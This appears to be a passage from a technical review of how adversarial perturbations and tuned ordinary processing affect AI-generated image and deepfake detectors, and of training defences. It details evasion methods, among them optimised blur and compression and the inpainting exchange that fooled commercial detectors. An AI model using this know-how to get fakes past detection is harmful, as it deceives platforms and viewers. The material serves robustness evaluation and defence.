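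In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) trained four convolutional and four CLIP-based detectors on the same images, then attacked them with full access to the models. Three attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image succeeded 100% of the time against all eight detectors. A universal perturbation succeeded more than 70% of the time. They concluded that CLIP-based detectors are not more robust to attack than convolutional ones.

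Their analysis also suggests why these detectors can still do better under corruption. They removed detail from test images in steps, starting with the finest, and measured how two comparable detectors performed. The CLIP-based detector reached its best accuracy without a band of fairly fine detail that the convolutional detector needed. Blur removes that detail first, so it harms the CLIP-based detector's accuracy less.

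An attacker with full access can follow the detector's gradient to alter whatever patterns the detector uses, coarse or fine. In the same experiments, perturbations against convolutional detectors consisted mostly of medium and fine patterns, and those against CLIP-based detectors mostly of medium and coarse ones. Relying on coarser patterns therefore protects a detector from corruptions that leave those patterns intact, but not from an attack that targets them.

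Two papers fit this explanation. In *RA-Det* (2026), UnivFD was more stable under mild JPEG compression and blur than NPR and FerretNet, which both use local pixel patterns. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), PGD at 8/255 defeated UnivFD, two other CLIP-based detectors (FatFormer and C2P-CLIP), NPR, and the frequency-based FreqNet. The score distributions of NPR and FatFormer collapsed most clearly, although NPR relies on local patterns and FatFormer on CLIP.

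The two DRCT detectors offer a closer comparison, because they share a training method and training images and differ mainly in their underlying network. After heavy degradation, the CLIP version scored 27 points higher than the convolutional one, but after medium degradation, the level meant to represent social networks, it scored seven points lower. Under the Diverse Input attack, both scored zero. Under the query attack, they were almost level in the main results of Mavali and colleagues, but the CLIP version was 13 points ahead in the appendix.

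The evidence for some protection is stronger when the attacker's surrogate comes from a different family of detectors than the target. De Rosa and colleagues found that attacks transferred between CLIP-based and convolutional detectors succeeded less than 46% of the time at the weaker of their two main strengths. CLIP-based detectors were also better than convolutional ones at recognising fakes perturbed using a detector from the other family. In tests by Mavali and colleagues, UnivFD kept an AUROC of 80.5% when the PGD attack was computed on DRCT-ConvB but fell to 18.0% when it was computed on DRCT-CLIP, so this protection fails once the attacker tries a CLIP-based surrogate.

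"Semantic" may also be the wrong word for the features that CLIP-based detectors use. Successful adversarial perturbations hardly change what a person sees in the picture, so they would not change the output of a detector that relied only on visible content. The features may be coarser than those of a convolutional network and still include patterns that mean nothing to a viewer.

Systems that do interpret content have their own weaknesses. Levy and Liebmann asked GPT-4o whether video frames were real or fake, and its AUROC was 73%, higher than either of their trained detectors achieved on the same collection. Adding faint text that implied an image was authentic reversed 6.6% of GPT-4o's correct verdicts on fakes. That rate is low, but Levy and Liebmann used the same kind of overlay on every image and did not search for the most effective wording.

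### A corruption outside the usual list

Even among corruptions, a good score on one may not predict a good score on another. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tests detectors on photographs in which a generator has repainted one region. Repainting usually leaves faint traces across the whole picture, and many detectors use them. Inpainting exchange restores all the original pixels outside the repainted region, which removes the traces there but leaves the fake content in place.

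| Detector | Blur (σ = 3) | JPEG quality 80 | Inpainting exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.519 |
| A CLIP-based detector | 0.728 | 0.770 | 0.673 |

These AUROC scores reverse the order of the two detectors. Corvi was far better under blur and compression, but close to chance after the exchange. The exchange was designed with knowledge of the kind of evidence detectors use, but it was not adjusted to any detector's outputs, so it counts as a corruption under the test used here to separate degradations from attacks. If good scores under blur and JPEG do not carry over to this operation, they are even less likely to carry over to changes an attacker has optimised against the detector.

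### Larger groups of detectors

A reliable rank correlation needs many more detectors, and some recent studies have them. The strongest result so far is the correlation of 0.81 in *REALIS* between detectors' scores on clean and processed images. It comes from 50 detectors, enough to rule out chance, although many are versions of the same design. There are still large exceptions. Gushchin and colleagues found that a retrained UnivFD did worse than the detector DMID on clean images but better after processing, with an AUROC of about 0.76 compared with 0.63 for DMID.

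The same data cannot yet show whether a good corruption score predicts a good adversarial score. Adversarial perturbations are one of the eleven groups of transformations in *REALIS* and are mixed into the same chains as blur and compression, so the overall processed score combines both kinds of change. A later analysis could use the recorded chains to separate them. However, the adversarial perturbations were not computed against each detector under test, so they would at best approximate a transfer attack.

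Testing more detectors does not help answer this question if the attack defeats nearly all of them. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) report that 15 of 17 detectors missed at least 95% of their attacked fakes. One of the 15 had missed only 8% in an earlier attempt with ordinary post-processing, making it another clear case of a detector that tolerates processing well but attacks hardly at all. But because 15 of the scores fall between 95% and 100%, a correlation would mostly reflect small accidental differences.

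A more informative study would test about as many detectors as the 60 that Mamede and colleagues trained, with an attack weak enough to leave their scores well spread out. With 60 detectors, even a correlation of about 0.25 would be statistically significant. The study would also have to account for clean accuracy, because the two kinds of robustness could look related only because both depend on it.

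### Do adversarial scores predict corruption scores?

A rank correlation is the same in both directions, so detectors' adversarial ranking predicts their corruption ranking as well as the reverse. For individual detectors, a bad adversarial score is a poor predictor of performance under corruption. UnivFD had an AUROC of 0.1% under the Diverse Input attack but 89.7% after heavy degradation. A good score under a weak attack is no better a predictor, since Corvi withstood the query attack in the main results but performed close to chance on heavily degraded images.

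True worst-case robustness would also guarantee robustness to corruption, but only within the same limits. If no change of up to 8/255 per pixel can alter a detector's classification of an image, then compression or noise that moves every pixel by eight brightness steps or fewer can't alter it either. The heavy degradation tested by Mavali and colleagues far exceeds that limit because it adds strong noise and resizes the image. A detector could meet the guarantee and still fail on such an image, much as the digit classifier described earlier resisted small attacks but did worse than an ordinary network under noise.

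## What happens when degradation and attack are combined?

An attacked image seldom reaches a detector unchanged. If a platform shrinks and compresses the upload first, it may destroy part of the perturbation, which helps the detector, but also part of the evidence that the image is fake, which makes detection harder. We can't tell which effect will be larger from corruption and adversarial scores measured separately. An attacker can also use degradation as the attack, by choosing the blur or compression that best hides a particular fake.

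### Attacked images that a platform then processes

Mavali and colleagues ran their five attacks at each level of degradation, using the four detectors compared in the previous section. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the detectors and datasets.

| Attack | No degradation | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 80.1 | 66.6 |
| Query | 73.8 | 65.7 | 57.1 |
| PGD on one surrogate | 48.8 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
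| Universal | 7.6 | 41.0 | 52.8 |
| Ensemble | 0.1 | 16.4 | 50.0 |
| Diverse Input | 0.0 | 1.5 | 28.2 |

Processing moves most of these scores towards 50%, the result of guessing, whether they start high or near zero. The rise from 0.1% to 50.0% under the ensemble attack is therefore not much of a recovery. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detectors caught 8.0% of the attacked and heavily degraded fakes, little more than the 5% that random flagging would catch. Without an attack, they caught 34.8% at the same level of degradation.

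The Diverse Input attack survived processing best. After medium degradation, which imitates processing by a typical social network, the detectors still ranked almost every pair of images in the wrong order. Mavali and colleagues suggest that the random resizing in this attack's search favours perturbations that don't depend on exact pixel positions. The universal attack was the most fragile, probably because a single pattern that must work on every image works by only a small margin on each one.

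UnivFD, the detector that degradation alone hurts least, also recovered the most from the ensemble attack. Its AUROC rose from 0.0% to 51.5% after medium degradation, while the other three detectors stayed below 9%. UnivFD's AUROC was still 38 points lower than on degraded images without an attack, and it reached only 6.0% under the Diverse Input attack.

However, UnivFD's lead may not be real, because the study's appendix is again inconsistent with its main results. The appendix's figures average to the same 51.5% for UnivFD, but to 52.5% for Corvi and 45.5% for DRCT-CLIP. After medium degradation, the average for the ensemble attack is 42.7% in the appendix and 16.4% in the main results. For the Diverse Input attack, the averages are 8.7% and 1.5%, so both sets of figures support the conclusion that this attack survives the kind of processing a social network applies.

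Eddoubi and colleagues found that compressing attacked images at JPEG quality 75 weakened the attack more against CLIP-based detectors than against convolutional ones. On CLIP-based detectors, compression reduced the attack success rate, measured as the relative drop in AUROC, from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. The attack mostly kept its effect on convolutional detectors, with success rates of 55.6–83.2% after compression. Eddoubi and colleagues had not designed the perturbations to survive processing, and they expected that doing so would make them transfer less well to unfamiliar detectors. In tests by Mavali and colleagues, however, the Diverse Input attack survived processing better than the plain ensemble attack and transferred at least as well.

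Demchenko and colleagues tested three detectors that reconstruct an image and measure the error. JPEG compression at quality 90 damaged the adversarial perturbations enough to raise the detectors' average AUROC slightly. As compression increased, damage to the evidence the detectors rely on outweighed this benefit, and blur had a similar effect. A platform therefore cannot rely on stronger compression to counter attacks on uploaded images.

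### Separating the attack's effect from the processing

The score of an attacked and processed image reflects two changes at once. To find out how much the attack contributed, a tester has to process the unattacked images in the same way:

**Cost of the attack after processing = score without the attack − score with the attack, both after processing**

By this measure, the Diverse Input attack lowers the four detectors' AUROC by 87.5 points without degradation, 78.6 after medium degradation and 38.4 after heavy degradation. The ensemble attack lowers it by 87.4, 63.7 and 16.6 points. The drops are smaller after heavy degradation partly because the degradation has already made the detectors less accurate.

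*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) shows how misleading a test without this control can be. Without any attack, the detector Gram-Net caught 93.54% of unprocessed fakes but only 0.48% after JPEG compression at quality 75. A tester who attacked the fakes, compressed them and compared the result with 93.54% would blame the attack for almost the whole drop, although it could have caused at most 0.48 percentage points of it. Blur instead raised the catch rate to 98.67%. The catch rate covers only fakes, so blur may have made Gram-Net call more images fake in general, including real ones.

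The paper's own attack, Tricker, passed this stricter test: every detector in the matched comparison caught a smaller share of the attacked fakes than of equally processed, unattacked ones. On average, those detectors caught 59% of the attacked fakes after blur, 32% after JPEG compression and 14% after enlargement to twice the original size.

Noise can hide differences between attacks as well as exaggerate them. *TIGA* (2026) tests an attack that changes a picture's generated content instead of adding a pattern afterwards. When Gaussian noise of σ = 0.10 was added, nearly all images from every attack in the comparison passed as real. The paper attributes this to the noise, which is strong enough to make the images unlike anything the detectors saw in training.

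The control is informative only if the attacked and unattacked images go through identical processing. One pattern in the results of Mavali and colleagues raises doubts about whether they did. UnivFD scored 89.7% on heavily degraded images without an attack. Under every attack except Diverse Input, it scored between 63.7% and 70.3% at the same level of degradation, regardless of how effective the attack had been before degradation. Even the query attack lowered its score by 21 points. Perhaps heavy degradation amplifies any earlier disturbance, but the same pattern would arise if the attacked images had been smaller than the others when the team degraded them. The results at the medium level vary much more with the strength of the attack, so they are better evidence of the attacks' own effects.

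Ordinary processing can also make harmless images look like attacked ones. Kim and colleagues tried to detect attacks by making small controlled changes to an image and recording how several detectors' scores shifted. Attacked images produced a characteristic pattern of shifts, which the team could identify well in a pilot test. But JPEG compression of harmless images produced nearly the same pattern, with a similarity of 0.964 at quality 70, where 1 means a perfect match. The similarity for other ordinary changes stayed below 0.90. Since most images online are JPEG-compressed, a platform using this check would have flagged many harmless uploads, and Kim and colleagues abandoned it.

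### Ordinary operations tuned against a detector

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) compresses and shrinks its test images to imitate fraudsters, but it does not adjust these changes based on the detector's output, so it measures robustness to natural corruption. Optimised degradations use the same kinds of operation but tune them against a detector.

*Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example for faces. Its attack, StatAttack, changes a fake image's exposure and adds blur and noise. Generated faces differ statistically from photographs, for instance in brightness range and amount of fine detail, and StatAttack tunes the three operations to reduce such differences. With full access to the detector, it fooled four ordinary image classifiers on 95.7% to 100% of fakes.

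StatAttack's noise and blur differ from ordinary degradation, though. The noise is an adversarial perturbation computed pixel by pixel, and the blur can vary from one pixel to the next, unlike the blur from a cheap lens or an editing app. Hou and colleagues also tested the components separately by computing changes on one detector and trying them on five others. The table gives the share of fakes that fooled each target.

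| Target | Noise only | Exposure and blur only |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| DenseNet | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| MobileNet | 32.4% | 43.4% |
| DCTA (frequency-based) | 3.2% | 17.1% |
| DFTD (frequency-based) | 4.8% | 20.5% |

Exposure and blur transferred better than the noise to four of the five target detectors, so the attack does not depend on the noise, its least ordinary component. The noise alone had almost no effect on the two frequency-based detectors.

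*Take Fake as Real* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses degradations closer to those of ordinary image handling. Its attack, R²BA, combines blur, JPEG compression, noise and a spot of light, and chooses their strengths using only the detector's scores. The paper also applies the four operations at random strengths, which allows a direct comparison between random and optimised degradation. The fake images come from the GenImage collection.

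| Detector | Fooled at random strengths | Fooled at searched strengths |
|---|---|---|
| FatFormer | 24.4% | 100% |
| UnivFD, trained with DRCT | 0.5% | 89.8% |
| ConvB, trained with DRCT | 29.2% | 100% |
| Average | 18.1% | 96.6% |

For nine in ten fakes, some combination of the four operations caused this version of UnivFD to miss the fake, even though it would have appeared almost perfectly robust to the same operations in an ordinary corruption test.

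The comparison is somewhat unequal because the random version makes one attempt per image and the search makes up to 1,000. Much of the gap appears to come from this difference. The search starts with 100 random combinations and checks for success after every hundred. Against ConvB, it needed 112 attempts on average, so at least 88% of the fakes must have evaded the detector with one of the initial random combinations. A detector can therefore have a low error rate at random strengths and still fail on nearly every image at some strength.

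Even a single operation can be enough to fool a detector. When Xie and colleagues varied only the JPEG compression, the search fooled the three detectors on 82.1% of fakes on average, compared with 75.8% for blur, 46.3% for noise and 20.0% for the light spot. JPEG quality sweeps like those described earlier average over images at each setting, so they cannot show that different images fail at different settings.

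Xie and colleagues also present R²BA as much stronger than standard attacks, but their comparison is weak. Their PGD attack had full access to the detectors and a perturbation budget of 20/255, yet it fooled them on only 25.4% of the GenImage fakes. Eddoubi and colleagues' white-box PGD attack defeated all seven of its target detectors with a smaller budget. The most likely explanation is that Xie and colleagues configured PGD poorly, so their result does not establish that tuned degradations are more dangerous than pixel perturbations.

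Further processing weakened R²BA but did not neutralise it. The average share of GenImage fakes that fooled the detectors fell from 96.6% to 71.7% after another round of JPEG compression, 61.9% after resizing, 54.0% after added noise and 50.0% after rotation. The tests did not include processed but unattacked fakes as a control, so the extra processing alone may have caused some of the remaining errors.

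More recent attacks often change the picture's content. In *TIGA*'s tests, 78.42% of its attacked images still passed as real after being shrunk to a quarter of their size, compared with less than 10% for PGD and each of three query attacks. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) considers content changes the greater practical threat, arguing that StatAttack and the RAID perturbations damage visual quality more than three times as much as content changes do. How much this damage matters depends on what viewers will accept. R²BA's images had an average structural similarity of 0.765 to the originals, which is a visible change, but people see blurred and compressed pictures online every day.

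### Restoring the original pixels

Many editing tools use latent diffusion models, which compress the whole picture into a small code and then rebuild it. This process leaves a faint trace even far from the edit, and detectors use that trace as evidence. The inpainting exchange from the previous section is not tuned to any detector, but it targets this trace by restoring the original pixels around the repainted region.

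The two commercial detectors in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* performed much better under ordinary corruptions than under the exchange. The table gives their accuracy on equal numbers of real and repainted photographs.

| Condition | Sightengine | Hive |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Blur (σ = 3) | 69.8% | 90.5% |
| Light spot | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| JPEG quality 80 | 83.1% | 88.5% |
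| Inpainting exchange | 55.5% | 54.8% |

Hive looks far more robust than Sightengine on the blur test. After the exchange, both are close to guessing because they call nearly every image real. Sightengine caught 12.0% of the exchanged fakes and Hive caught 10.2%, while each flagged about 1% of the real photographs. An operator who checked only whether flagged images were fake would see few mistakes and might never notice the fakes that were missed.

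A further experiment by Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu showed that Corvi, which had scored well on ordinary inpainting, was mainly detecting the compress-and-rebuild step rather than the edit. When they passed real photographs through that step without repainting anything, Corvi classified 91% of them as fake. It also classified 89% of ordinary repainted photographs as fake, but only 11% after the exchange, although the repainted content was the same.

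When edits covered up to 5% of the picture, B-Free, a detector designed to avoid such shortcuts, caught 95% of ordinary fakes but only 51% of exchanged ones. When edits covered more than 40%, it caught 100% and 99% respectively. B-Free can evidently detect generated content when there is enough of it, but its success with small edits depended largely on the trace elsewhere in the picture. These results partly answer the objection that the typical repainted region, at about 4% of the picture, is simply hard to detect because it is small.

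The exchange can also happen in ordinary editing. Photoshop's Generative Fill and two open-source tools can already preserve most of the original background, and Corvi's accuracy on their unmodified output was between 56.7% and 58.1%. Someone retouching a photograph could produce such an image without knowing about detectors. Because the exchange brings a picture closer to the original photograph, a limit on visible damage would not rule it out.

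### Scoring each image by its worst result

A tester can measure some of the danger from optimised degradations without running a search. The method is to publish a fixed grid of ordinary operations and strengths, apply all of them to every image, and count an image as an error if any version gets the wrong verdict:

**Worst-of-grid error = E over (x, y) of max over g in G of 1[f(g(x)) ≠ y]**

Here G is the grid, which should include the unchanged image, and g(x) is one processed version of the image x. This is the adversarial error defined at the beginning, except that a short public list replaces the enormous set of pixel perturbations.

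Suppose a detector catches all 100 unprocessed fakes but misses 10 of them when any one of three operations is applied. The worst-of-three error depends on how much the three groups of missed fakes overlap.

| Overlap between the missed fakes | Worst-of-three error |
|---|---|
| The same ten each time | 10% |
| Statistically independent | 27.1% |
| A different ten each time | 30% |

In general, the error is at least the highest single-operation error and at most the sum of the single-operation errors, capped at 100%. The ordinary average is 10% in all three cases, and so is the error under the single worst operation, which is the kind of figure that *Detecting Deepfakes via Hamiltonian Dynamics* reports as its worst case. Neither figure shows whether a detector is vulnerable on ten images or on thirty.

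Published results usually give only a wide range for how often an attacker could succeed by choosing the most effective corruption for each fake. Hive missed 18% of the repainted fakes under blur, 20% under the light spot and 22% under JPEG compression. An attacker who could choose among the three would succeed on at least 22% of the fakes and at most 60%. The true figure is probably well below 60%, because Hive missed 16.6% of the fakes before any further processing and is likely to have missed many of the same ones each time. Calculating it requires the detector's verdict on every version of every image. Researchers already collect these verdicts when they run a corruption test, but they rarely publish them.

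The worst-of-grid error, which counts an image as wrong if any condition causes an error, depends strongly on the size of the grid. If each of 100 conditions independently caused errors on 1% of images, it would be 63%. Two detectors are therefore comparable only on the same grid, and the tester should also report the average error. Random operations need fixed seeds, since each new sample of noise can cause another error.

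The tester should also run real images through the same grid and count how many are flagged as fake in at least one version, because a detector that calls everything fake would never miss a fake. The operating threshold has to stay fixed throughout, since a platform does not know which operation an image has been through and cannot choose a threshold for each.

This test is safer to share than an attack because it uses everyday operations and nobody has to develop or release a search tool. The tester can publish the grid and overall error rates without listing which combination defeated a named service on which image.

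The grid should include some combinations of operations, because results for single operations do not predict results for combinations. In one of the tests by Xie and colleagues, blur alone fooled FatFormer on 18% of fakes, while blur followed by JPEG compression fooled it on 87%. For UnivFD, adding compression to blur reduced the share from 12% to 2%. Even with combinations, the grid covers only some strengths of each operation, so the error it measures is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve by tuning the same operations. It sets no limit on the error from PGD perturbations, which the grid does not include.

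## Does training against one protect against the other?

Developers can make a detector more robust by training it on altered images. Augmentation degrades the images at random, while adversarial training alters them to fool the detector as it learns. Augmentation weakens some attacks but barely affects the strongest ones. Adversarial training protects better against attacks but often lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the few studies that also tested degraded images have conflicting results on whether it helps there.

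### Random copies and worst-case copies

Training adjusts a detector's parameters, θ, to reduce its average loss on labelled images. Augmentation replaces an image x with a randomly degraded copy T(x):

**Minimise over θ: E over (x, y) and T of L(T(x), y)**

Adversarial training replaces it with the most damaging version that the perturbation budget allows:

**Minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)**

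Researchers call the second formula a min-max objective because the inner search raises the loss and the outer one lowers it. Developers approximate the inner maximum with an attack such as PGD. At each training step they attack the current detector, then update it on the resulting images. They run the attack again at the next step because the update has changed the detector.

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each round of PGD adds another pair. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024) used five rounds in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, so each step took about six times as much computation. Blurring or compressing an image takes very little computation by comparison.

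Training against corruptions and training against adversarial perturbations can be nearly identical, except that the latter searches for the perturbation. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yang, 2026) gives the detector a clean image and a degraded copy, and penalises differences between the two in its features or predictions. The largest gains, 15.7% to 17.9%, came under JPEG compression. Khan and colleagues' method, AFSL, also penalises differences in features, but it uses PGD to make the second copy. It adds a penalty that pushes the features of real and fake videos apart.

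In *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025) draw K ordinary operations for each training image, such as recompression, slight resampling or replacing the image's grain, and train on whichever one raises the loss most. With K = 1, this is augmentation. A larger K makes it more like adversarial training, but it still searches over ordinary operations instead of pixel perturbations, so it mainly prepares a detector for degradations optimised to fool it.

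### Does training on degraded images help against attacks?

Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*. They trained two versions of a detector based on Swin, a type of transformer, applying blur and JPEG compression with a probability of 10% each for one version and 50% each for the other. The table gives five attacks' success rates, which are high enough to suggest that the attacker had full access to the detector.

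| Attack | Trained with 10% blur and JPEG | Trained with 50% blur and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 98.8% | 86.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 98.3% | 92.7% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 87.3% |
| S²I | 100.0% | 80.9% |
| FPBA | 100.0% | 99.2% |

I-FGSM resembles PGD without a random starting point, and MI-FGSM adds momentum to the search. S²I and FPBA randomly vary the image's frequency spectrum at each step. FPBA, which Diao and colleagues propose, also averages over several small networks added to the surrogate.

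The extra augmentation lowered the success rates of the first four attacks by 6 to 19 percentage points but changed FPBA's by less than one point. An attacker who can choose the method would therefore succeed almost every time, with or without the augmentation. The weaker attacks may succeed less often only because the damaging changes are harder to find, since those changes evidently still exist.

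Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though it lacks a matched comparison. Mavali and colleagues note that all four of their detectors had been trained on common transformations, yet the Diverse Input attack defeated every one.

Augmentation may give so little protection because its objective is an average, which rewards the detector for using any evidence that helps on most copies. If half the training copies keep their fine pixel patterns, the detector can keep using those patterns when they are present, and an attacker can forge them. The detector may also learn to use coarser patterns that survive compression, but its training does not make those hard to forge either.

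Blur and compression mostly remove evidence, whereas an attack can replace it with misleading evidence. The inpainting exchange in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* does this without optimisation. It restores natural high-frequency statistics that would be missing from blurred or compressed training copies of a fake.

Training on Gaussian noise is a partial exception. In Kindermans and Staats' experiment, it protected only against changes much smaller than the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel, and the guarantees of randomised smoothing are limited in the same way.

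### Does training against attacks help with degraded images?

Mavali and colleagues hardened UnivFD by replacing its CLIP backbone with RobustCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially trained to keep its features stable under small perturbations. They then trained only the final linear layer, on the same images as before. With this approach, new detectors don't need their own adversarial training. UnivFD-R2 uses a backbone trained against perturbations of up to 2/255, and UnivFD-R4 uses one trained against perturbations of up to 4/255.

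The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the three datasets. All attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Test images | UnivFD | UnivFD-R2 | UnivFD-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.4 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| Medium degradation | 89.5 | 85.8 | 82.6 |
| Heavy degradation | 89.7 | 84.1 | 81.1 |
| Diverse Input attack | 0.1 | 60.5 | 72.2 |
| Diverse Input, then medium degradation | 6.0 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Diverse Input, then heavy degradation | 47.9 | 72.8 | 74.5 |

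(The study's text gives 68.9 and 75.7 for the hardened detectors under the Diverse Input attack, which does not match its own table.)

As the training budget rose, resistance to the attack increased and the score on heavily degraded images fell. Most of that fall was a general loss of accuracy that also appeared on clean images. UnivFD-R4 scored 8.6 points below UnivFD on heavily degraded images and 7.0 points below it on clean ones. For UnivFD-R2, the gaps were 5.6 and 3.1 points. The additional loss from hardening under heavy degradation was therefore only 1.6 to 2.5 points, and the test set of 1,500 images is too small to establish such a difference firmly. Under medium degradation, the additional loss was close to zero.

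The loss looks larger at a fixed false positive rate of 5%. UnivFD-R2 caught 62.4% of clean fakes but 48.1% of heavily degraded ones, and UnivFD-R4 fell from 54.4% to 45.3%. The original UnivFD caught 65.9% of clean fakes and between 62% and 66% of heavily degraded ones, depending on which of the study's tables is correct. A platform that expects heavy degradation and few attacks would do better with the original detector.

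On images that were both attacked and degraded, the hardened detectors did far better than the unhardened ones. Under the Diverse Input attack, medium degradation raised UnivFD-R2's AUROC by 15 points, presumably because it damaged what remained of the perturbation more than it damaged the evidence the detector relies on.

Khan and colleagues found more encouraging results with manipulated face videos. They started from RealForensics, a detector trained on videos of real people talking, and compared three kinds of adversarial training. TRADES is a standard variant that penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy. They trained each detector on three kinds of face manipulation and tested it on a fourth. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

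| Training | No attack | PGD | StatAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Standard adversarial training | 78.4 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 76.7 | 67.2 |
| AFSL | 89.8 | 80.7 | 73.9 |

AFSL lowered performance on unattacked videos by less than two points, compared with 13 for standard adversarial training. It was trained on PGD perturbations but also helped against StatAttack, which partly uses ordinary image operations.

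Khan and colleagues then applied seven common distortions at five severities. AFSL beat the other detectors under most conditions, even though such distortions had been deliberately kept out of training. They credit the adversarial term, which they think discourages the detector from depending on details that small changes can disturb. But the test does not isolate that term, because AFSL also pushes real and fake videos apart, and the experiments that removed one component at a time measured only resistance to PGD. The distortion results appear as curves without exact scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

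Differences in training could explain why the two studies disagree. RealForensics with AFSL was trained without blur or compression augmentation, so adversarial training could still improve its tolerance of them. Mavali and colleagues' detectors had already been trained on common transformations, and UnivFD lost less than two points under heavy degradation to begin with. Adversarial training may partly substitute for augmentation but add little when a detector has already been trained with it. Training one detector with each method, separately and together, would test this.

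### High frequencies, low frequencies and small budgets

In a study of object recognition, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training and Gaussian noise augmentation both improve tolerance of corruptions that mainly affect fine detail, such as noise and blur, but reduce tolerance of those that mainly affect coarse patterns, such as fog and low contrast. A network that learns to ignore fine patterns loses less accuracy when noise or blur disturbs them, but it depends more on the coarse patterns that fog obscures.

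An average over many corruptions can therefore rise or fall depending on which ones a benchmark includes and on the perturbation budget used in training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions* that adversarial training can be a strong defence against corruptions if the budget is well chosen. The best budgets are smaller than those used to resist attacks, because a large budget lowers accuracy on all images, including corrupted ones.

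This explanation applies only partly to deepfake detectors, because many of them use fine detail as their main evidence that an image is fake. An object classifier can stop relying on fine detail and still recognise a cat by its outline.

The faint checkerboard in the earlier example has pixels that are alternately two brightness levels above and below the average. A detector could measure it by adding the pixel values at the pattern's brighter positions, subtracting those at the darker positions and dividing by the number of pixels. The result is 2 for the fake and about 0 for a real image. An attacker with a budget of one level per pixel can lower the fake's result to 1 and raise the real image's to about 1, so this measurement no longer separates them. Adversarial training that attacks both classes at this budget or above will therefore teach the detector to ignore the checkerboard. A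 trace with a strength of 20 levels would remain detectable at a budget of eight, because the fake would measure at least 12 and the real image at most about 8.

A detector that relies mainly on faint traces may have little evidence left after adversarial training. When Diao and colleagues adversarially trained CNNSpot, a convolutional detector, its accuracy on clean images was between 50% and 55% in all four attempts, close to guessing. They suggest that the detector first learned low-level artefacts of the fakes, and that the attacks destroyed these before it had learned anything more stable.

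Their attempts with UnivFD failed differently. On images from one generator, the detector trained with TRADES had a clean accuracy of 95.5%, but its accuracy fell to zero under a PGD attack. UnivFD normally keeps CLIP fixed, so training can only change how the last layer weighs CLIP's features. If the attacker can change all the useful features, no choice of weights will help. Mavali and colleagues avoided this problem by hardening the backbone itself, although they tested it with weaker, mostly transfer-based attacks.

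The frequency account does not fit the hardened UnivFD well. The heavy degradation mainly affects fine detail, so the results of Yin and colleagues would suggest an improvement. But UnivFD already relied on fairly coarse features, so it had little to gain. Corvi would be a better test, because it lost almost 30 points under the same degradation. A hardened Corvi might lose fewer points but start from a much lower clean score.

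UnivFD-R2, trained with the lower budget, scored higher than UnivFD-R4 on heavily degraded images (84.1 versus 81.1), as the work of Kireev and colleagues would suggest. But UnivFD-R2 also dropped further from its clean score, so its advantage came from being more accurate in general. The study did not test whether a backbone trained with a budget well below 2/255 would beat the original on degraded images.

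JPEG compression removes fine detail, but at low quality it also adds visible edges between blocks. *FAIR* (2026) tested a training method meant to make detectors less dependent on local texture. The method raised the accuracy of PatchCraft, which compares areas of rich and poor texture, by 18.55% at quality 95 but lowered it at quality 50. *FAIR* attributes the drop to the block edges. A detector that doesn't need fine traces may still make errors when a corruption adds new patterns.

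### The DUMB benchmark

Adversarial training can also fail to protect against attacks on unfamiliar images. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested this on five face-manipulation detectors, using three attacks with a budget of 9/255 each: PGD, FPBA and FGSM, which takes a single large step along the gradient. DUMB stands for "dataset sources, model architecture and balance", three ways an attacker's situation can differ from a defender's.

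Serrano and colleagues trained each detector normally and with eleven mixtures of 80% clean and 20% attacked images. They trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on both that collection and Celeb-DF, which contains a different kind of face swap. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the detectors and attacks. "Same" means the attack came from a detector with the target's architecture, and "other" means it came from a detector with a different one.

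| Attacked images in training | FaceForensics++, same | FaceForensics++, other | Celeb-DF, same | Celeb-DF, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD from several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three from several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
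| FPBA from several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

On FaceForensics++, training on attacked images helped greatly, and training on a mixture of attacks and architectures protected best against attacks from another architecture. On Celeb-DF, most kinds of this training slightly raised the error rate, and the best one lowered it by only 3.5 to 7 points.

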